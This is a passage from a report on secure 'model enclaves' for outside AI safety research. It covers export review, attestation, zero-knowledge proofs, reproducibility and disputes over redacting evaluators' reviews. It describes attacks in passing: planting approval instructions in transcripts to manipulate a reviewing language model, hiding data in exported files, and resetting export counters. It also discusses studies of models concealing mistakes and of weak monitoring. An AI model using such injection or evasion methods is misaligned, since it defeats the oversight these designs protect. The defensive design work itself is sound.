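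A dishonest researcher also has more to gain in a model enclave than in a data service, because the weights are very valuable and researchers normally cannot read them. Ritchie and colleagues know of no evidence that researchers have hidden data in ordinary statistical outputs, and point out that researchers have little reason to, since they can already see the data. The data services' experience is therefore mostly evidence about catching honest mistakes.

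Two papers propose testing a trained model's file instead of reading it. GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from an eight-month British project, calls for several tests and an expert to interpret them. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, a software package that checks for risky settings before training and attacks the model afterwards. A typical attack tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

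A model enclave could run similar tests on probes, autoencoders and adapters. It could give each file to an attack program that tries to predict the model's weights, then score the predictions against the real ones. This would take time and expertise, but Ritchie and colleagues note that researchers rarely ask to export a trained model, which makes a detailed review practical. Requests to export adapters would probably also be rare enough for this.

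Passing such a test is weak evidence that a file is safe unless someone has measured what the test can detect. Brännvall and colleagues point out that an attack may fail because the file is safe or because the attack is poor. They recommend validating each test on cases with known leaks. An enclave's staff could hide data in 50 sample files and count how many the test catches. If it catches all 50, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 6% of files altered in the same way. A thief who uses a new hiding method might still get past it.

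### Releases that add up

A reviewer who looks at only one file would not notice that several teams' exports can together reveal a weight matrix. Suppose an enclave lets each team export activations for 1,000 tokens from the output of the same weight matrix, as long as each file passes review. If 20 teams choose different tokens, they will have activations for 20,000 tokens between them. If they also know the inputs, that is more than the 16,384 needed to solve for a square matrix in the example model.

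The running total therefore has to cover more than bytes. For each model version, it should count the activation lists exported from each layer, the transcripts exported, and the tokens scored for researchers after each prompt. It should also record which prompts went into each average, so that the airlock can refuse a new average over nearly the same prompts. HBS tells researchers not to resubmit tables it has already cleared or add results to a cleared file. A similar rule would help a model enclave keep its totals accurate.

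A dishonest researcher might also tamper with the total. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a design to prevent this. It is one author's Internet-Draft, a working paper posted through the body that sets many internet standards, and it has no standing as a standard. Its central principle, "Computation is not authority to release", matches the distinction between access and export.

The table illustrates four problems that the draft covers, using a monthly allowance of 10 MB.

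| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reset counter | A team exports 10 MB, then restores a saved copy of the machine from before the export, when the counter read zero | Keep the counter where restoring the machine cannot lower it |
| Replayed approval | A researcher uses last month's approval to send a new file | Tie each approval to one file's fingerprint and one recipient, and let it work only once |
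| Simultaneous requests | Two requests for 6 MB each arrive together, and the airlock finds 10 MB available for both | Deduct the allowance before releasing anything |
| Another way out | Data leaves through a debugging tool or an error report | Close every other exit or send it through the airlock |

Das has written a trial version of the software but lists important gaps. The database that stores the counter has no hardware protection against being reset, and the software does not block other ways for data to leave through the hardware. The remedies are sensible, and an enclave could adopt most of them without the rest of the design. They ensure that only approved files leave, but someone still has to decide which files to approve.

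### Who should review

The developer's staff are best at recognising secrets. They would know, for instance, that an odd setting in a log file reveals a training method. But they have an interest in the findings and could use a security objection to delay an embarrassing one. Hurel and colleagues add that commercial pressure and the pace of development can give even well-meaning developers blind spots.

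An independent reviewer has less reason than the developer to suppress a finding, but might occasionally let a confidential setting through. Telling the reviewer the developer's secrets would help, but it would add another person who could leak them.

Data services differ in who reviews exports. On the ERICA platform, the project's chief investigator usually appoints the person who approves exports, so the reviewer may favour the research team. *The challenges of replication* compares two English health data services. In one, a fellow analyst had to check results before export, but the system did not enforce this. In the other, NHS England, an independent team checked them.

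Brännvall and colleagues see a conflict of interest when an organisation chooses the tests for its own model, and want testing kept separate from the decision to release. In a model enclave, the developer could list the protected facts and set the automatic checks before the research begins. An independent reviewer would then decide what could be exported. The developer could object only by naming an item on the list within a fixed time, perhaps five working days, and a second independent reviewer would settle the dispute. The developer could always see the files' types and sizes, but would need the evaluators' permission to see their contents.

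This arrangement works only if the list is specific. An entry such as "anything commercially sensitive" would give the developer a veto over almost any result.

### A language model as reviewer

A language model running inside the enclave could check files against the developer's list without showing the list to the independent reviewer or the files to the developer. It could read 200 transcripts in minutes, and it might flag a sentence that indirectly reveals the number of layers, which a keyword search would miss.

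A reviewing model's main weakness is that the files it reads can contain instructions. A researcher could get the model under study to write a transcript that includes a message telling the reviewer to approve the file. If the reviewing model is public, the researcher can test messages on a copy outside the enclave until one works. The enclave can make this harder by choosing at random among several reviewing models, so that a message must work on all of them to be reliable.

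A language model also has no special ability to read a list of 16,384 decimals or spot a well-designed code hidden in ordinary wording.

Refusals can leak secrets too. Suppose the reviewer refuses only files that make a true statement about the number of layers. A researcher could submit a note saying that the model has more than 64 layers and see whether it passes. Seven such notes would be enough to identify the number from 128 possibilities. Human reviewers could make the same mistake. Reviewers should refuse every statement about a protected fact, true or false, and the enclave should limit resubmissions. A language model's written explanation could reveal even more, so it should give the researcher only one of a few fixed reasons.

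The model under study should not review its own exports, because a model that conceals its behaviour might help conceal the evidence. Another model could reasonably refuse files or refer them to people, but it should not release transcripts or numerical files on its own. SACRO's statement likewise describes automation as a first check before staff decide, and calls for thorough testing before any data service adopts it. The Scottish trial is not evidence that language models can review exports reliably, because SACRO's software applied fixed rules that people can read.

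### One request through the airlock

Suppose a university team is studying whether the example model conceals its mistakes when it reports on programming work. The model is commercially available, but the developer keeps its width, number of layers and raw reasoning secret. The team may export 10 MB a month, under the limit that accounts for compression. It asks to export five files.

| File | Size requested | Decision | Size released |
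|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy table | 1 KB | Release | 1 KB |
| 200 transcripts with reasoning | 1.6 MB | Release without most of the reasoning | About 0.8 MB |
| Probe direction | 33 KB | Keep inside | None |
| 10,000 activation vectors | 328 MB | Refuse, and offer a reduced version | 1 MB |
| Adapter | 105 MB | Refuse, and offer scores and the training recipe | A few KB |

The accuracy table gives a probe's rounded scores on four sets of 1,000 prompts. It reports them at ten evenly spaced depths to hide the model's number of layers. A reviewer reads the short program that produced the scores and finds that it only counts correct answers, so the table can be exported.

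The enclave picked 150 of the 200 transcripts at random, and the team chose the other 50. A trusted server recomputes the text to limit hidden data, and a language model checks it for protected facts. The final answers can leave because customers can buy the same kind of output. The raw reasoning is worth more to a rival, but it is also the team's evidence that the model knew about its mistakes. The reviewers therefore read 20 transcripts and release short excerpts from each, and they keep the full reasoning inside the enclave for other approved researchers.

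The probe direction is an average over 3,000 prompts on each side, so it reveals little about any one prompt, but the number of entries in it would reveal the model's width. The enclave therefore stores it under a name that the team can cite, and other approved researchers can run it there. If the developer had already published the width, the reviewers could release a copy that staff had retrained and rounded.

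The activation vectors would use up nearly three years of the team's allowance. They could also reveal the prompts and, together with the matching inputs, much of a weight matrix. The team wants to plot how honest and dishonest reports differ, which doesn't require all 16,384 values of each vector. The enclave reduces each vector to 50 values, using the same projection for every team, and releases those.

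A team trains an adapter to make the model admit its mistakes. The adapter file is ten times the monthly export allowance, and no available test could rule out hidden data in a file that size. The team instead exports the training recipe, which does not remove any safeguards, and the model's scores before and after training. The adapter stays in the enclave, where other approved groups can test it.

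The airlock deducts about 1.8 MB from the team's allowance and records the 200 transcripts and 10,000 reduced vectors in the totals for that model version. The log gives the reason for each refusal so the team can appeal to a different reviewer.

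## Publishing and checking findings made inside an enclave

The university team in the airlock example can now publish its accuracy table, 200 transcripts without most of their reasoning, 10,000 reduced activation vectors and a training recipe. Suppose its paper claims that the model often knows about mistakes it leaves out of its reports. The limits that protect the weights also make this claim harder to check, because readers cannot examine the probe, read the missing reasoning or run the model.

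### What a reader needs

| Item | What a reader can check with it | What an enclave could usually release |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether the test measures what the paper claims | All of them, unless the evaluator needs to keep them secret |
| Code | Whether the scores follow from the outputs | Most of it, apart from lines that reveal protected facts |
| Model version | Whether the result applies to the model on sale | An arbitrary identifier or a fingerprint |
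| Raw outputs | Whether the researchers graded the answers sensibly | A sample, often without the reasoning |
| Intermediate data | Whether a probe detects deception or something that merely accompanies it | Summaries and reduced versions |
| Record of every run | Whether the researchers tried many tests and reported the best | A count, which takes a few bytes |

If only results agreed in advance can leave the enclave, readers may get a score and the code but no raw outputs. A limit on how much data can leave allows plenty of text but few activations, and a query budget restricts the text too. Readers therefore mostly lose raw outputs and intermediate data, which they need to judge whether the score supports the conclusion.

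A small random sample can make up for some of this. Suppose a program graded 5,000 transcripts and the enclave released 150 of them at random. If a reader regrades all 150 and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the program got no more than about 2% wrong. If they had only 20 random transcripts and found no mistakes, they could rule out only error rates above 14% with the same confidence.

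### Three ways to check a result

A reader may want to confirm that the computation ran as described and that nobody altered the number afterwards. Another team may want to repeat the computation to see whether it gets the same number, or test the same claim by other means, such as new prompts, a different kind of probe or another model.

A result can pass the first two checks and still be wrong. Suppose the team's probe responds to apologetic wording instead of knowledge of a mistake. The team can prove that it ran the probe, and anyone with access can repeat the run and get the same score, so only a different method is likely to expose the error.

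How closely a repeat should match depends on what has changed. An exact rerun can match to the last bit, but with 1,000 new prompts, chance alone moves the score. If the true rate of concealment is 9%, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

so a gap of up to about 2.5 percentage points is unremarkable. Readers therefore need the number of prompts as well as the score.

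### What attestation proves

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extended attestation to people who were never involved in the test. Their design has three steps:

1. The developer can load a model into an enclave and have it compressed there. The enclave publishes an attestation that the small version came from the large one.
2. The auditor loads encrypted test code and data into a fresh enclave, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test, produces a single overall result and publishes a signed record of it in a public log.
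3. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the enclave checks that its fingerprint matches the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model and its audit result.

The record from the second step has roughly the form

A = Sign(software, H(M), H(C + D), H(R))

where H is a fingerprint, M the model, C the test code, D the test data and R the result. A reader can confirm that all four belong together without seeing the weights or the questions.

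The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table gives its costs and its accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
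| Graphics chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues reported that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor. By their own prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. They gave that figure as 21.7, which is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip. They expected enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. The enclave in Pour Demain's later trial added far less overhead than that, even with a much larger model.

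The accuracy scores illustrate a limit of attestation. The enclave could truthfully certify 51.4% for the compressed model, even though the uncompressed model did better. It could also certify 57.4%, the same model's score when answers that the scoring program could not read are left out. Readers would have to decide which figure is fair.

Attestation also does not reveal whether the model recognised the test, or how many other tests the researchers ran. If a team runs 20 independent tests of an effect that does not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one positive result. It could then publish a genuine attestation for that result alone. The enclave can prevent this by logging every run, including abandoned ones, and attaching the total to each published result.

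Readers also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But each extra enclave holds another copy of the model and the questions, and a flaw in any enclave could leak both.

### Proofs that do not rely on secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced an answer without revealing its weights or requiring trust in a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the developer computes a proof that running those weights on the prompt gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one has almost no chance of passing.

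This was impractical for large models until recently. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the company and its academic partners presented a prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token:

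- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 chip with 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 to 21 seconds.
- Each graphics chip has to do about 72 times as much work as it would without proofs, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

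At that speed, proving 12,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would take about two and a half days on one chip. An evaluator could spend that long on an important result, though a commercial service could not do so for every customer.

Each proof is about 4,600 times as large as the text it covers, so exporting even one would exceed the 10 MB monthly allowance, which accounts for compressed weights. A trusted program inside the enclave could check the proofs and export only a list of passes and failures, but readers would have to trust the enclave again. A better solution is a separate allowance for operator-generated proofs, since a researcher who cannot control the proving program cannot easily hide data in its output.

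FlashProve itself also needs checking. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and reveals nothing else, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified, and a bug in it could leak information about the weights. FlashProve also proves only that a model gave a reply, so a probe score or steering experiment would need its own proof.

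### Repeating the work later

A second approved team could rerun the experiment inside the enclave and export only whether its score matched. Almost no data would leave the enclave, but the developer would have to reserve computing time and the first team would have to share its prompts. If the second team reuses the first team's code, it will repeat any bugs. Writing new code from the paper's description is slower, but it also tests whether the result came from a bug in the original code.

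No team appears to have published a rerun of another's experiment inside a model enclave. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI and Singapore's institute tested the same model with different prompts, so neither checked the other's result. The closest cases are reviews of Anthropic's own analysis by METR, a non-profit evaluator. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. METR was checking an argument and its data rather than rerunning an experiment, but its reviews show that an outsider with access can catch errors for readers without it.

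Rerunning an experiment requires the original model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice that it would withdraw its Codex models, on which many published papers depended. It later restored access for approved researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise makes later reruns possible but does not entitle outsiders to perform them. An enclave would also have to keep the serving code and numerical settings, since small changes in either can alter the outputs. A published fingerprint of the weights would let readers confirm that a later team used the same model.

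The files behind a result need similar protection. The university team's transcripts, activation vectors and adapter total about 435 MB, so storage space is no reason to delete them, and the ERICA platform already archives its exports. METR (2026) sorts confidential material into six levels and restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. Those rules protect secrets, but readers also need to be sure that the evidence will still exist, unaltered, if someone questions the finding.

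To provide it, the enclave can publish a fingerprint of each stored file alongside the paper. If the file is short or easy to guess, the fingerprint should also cover a long random number, r:

c = H(r, file)

Without the random value r, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 1,001 possible scores on a 1,000-prompt test and see which one matched. The enclave keeps r with the file and gives both to an approved checker later. The fingerprint can reveal tampering, but a deleted file can't be recovered from it, so an independent body should hold a second encrypted copy.

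Repeating the work on an open-weight model avoids these problems because anyone can download the model. Anthropic did this with its natural language autoencoders and with FlashProve. Others can then test whether the method works and look for mistakes in the code, but they still cannot tell whether a closed model behaves as the developer reported. If the university team's result does not appear in an open model, the two models may differ.

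### Who controls publication

Even after the airlock releases the evidence, a contract may let the developer review the paper in advance, redact parts of it, delay it or veto it. A veto damages readers' trust most, because they cannot know whether less favourable papers exist. A long delay can have much the same effect if the developer has replaced the model by the time the paper appears.

These powers vary across METR's agreements. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the missing text mattered. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed five passages of text among the non-public evidence it had received. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,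 METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information from it.

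### METR's October 2026 review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in July. One section argued that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. It relied solely on the internal version of the report because METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered employee-like access.

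Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk was low is less reassuring than it sounds, because it could change as models become more capable.

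Examples in the internal version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring, which looks for dangerous behaviour when staff use the models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) leaves out those examples, though it has a long appendix on the monitoring, with sections on automated checks, measures that block actions, and limitations.

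Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording and clarity, but changed none of its conclusions. Readers therefore got METR's actual opinion, but not the examples behind it. They know the missing evidence made the monitoring look worse, but not whether the monitoring had missed one unusual incident or failed repeatedly. Other experts cannot examine the examples and argue for a different interpretation.

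### The argument over redaction

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors. An example of a monitor failing, for instance, might teach someone how to get past it. The company says other information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It prefers to show both kinds to evaluators, who can then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

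Commercial secrecy can also have a safety rationale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. People who think AI is advancing too fast have some reason to support such redactions.

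*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the opposite case. Cotra thinks readers may have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Companies learn how to make their models safer mainly from what their competitors publish. Outside scientists can bring different incentives to the discussion, since they would share the harm from a disaster but gain less from rapid progress. Published evidence also helps people tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company.

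METR's account of the redacted evidence supports her argument. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it meant. A larger group of experts could be especially useful in such a case, but only those two groups could read the evidence.

Redaction can also make a borderline result look clearer than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied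 a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The case for redaction is strongest for training methods and working attacks, where the details are dangerous or valuable. It is much weaker for error bars, sample sizes and the number of times a safeguard failed, which take up a few bytes and could do little for a rival. Even Cotra accepts some limits. She notes that METR published its methods for investigating the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code.

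### Saying what is missing

When evidence has to stay secret, researchers can still tell readers that it exists and how much it matters. Under the terms of its November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could at least tell that they were relying on METR's judgement for much of the argument.

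Publishing successive versions of a review also lets readers see what changed after the company responded. In May, METR released its original review of the February report along with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. An appendix explained the differences.

An enclave could require a similar statement with every paper. For each withheld item, the statement would give the type of file, the reason for withholding it, who can still examine it, and whether it strengthened or weakened the finding. The university team might write: "We read the full reasoning for all 200 transcripts. The enclave released excerpts from 20 because the developer protects raw reasoning. The withheld reasoning supports our conclusion in most cases, and approved researchers can read it." The developer could object to a detail that reveals a protected fact, but not to the statement as a whole.

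METR found that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret. The two sides can reduce this problem by agreeing on broad categories, such as "training method" or "monitoring failure", before the research begins. They should also set a deadline for the developer's review, after which the researchers may publish. If a dispute remains, the independent reviewer from the airlock could read the withheld material and publish a short opinion on whether the paper describes it fairly.
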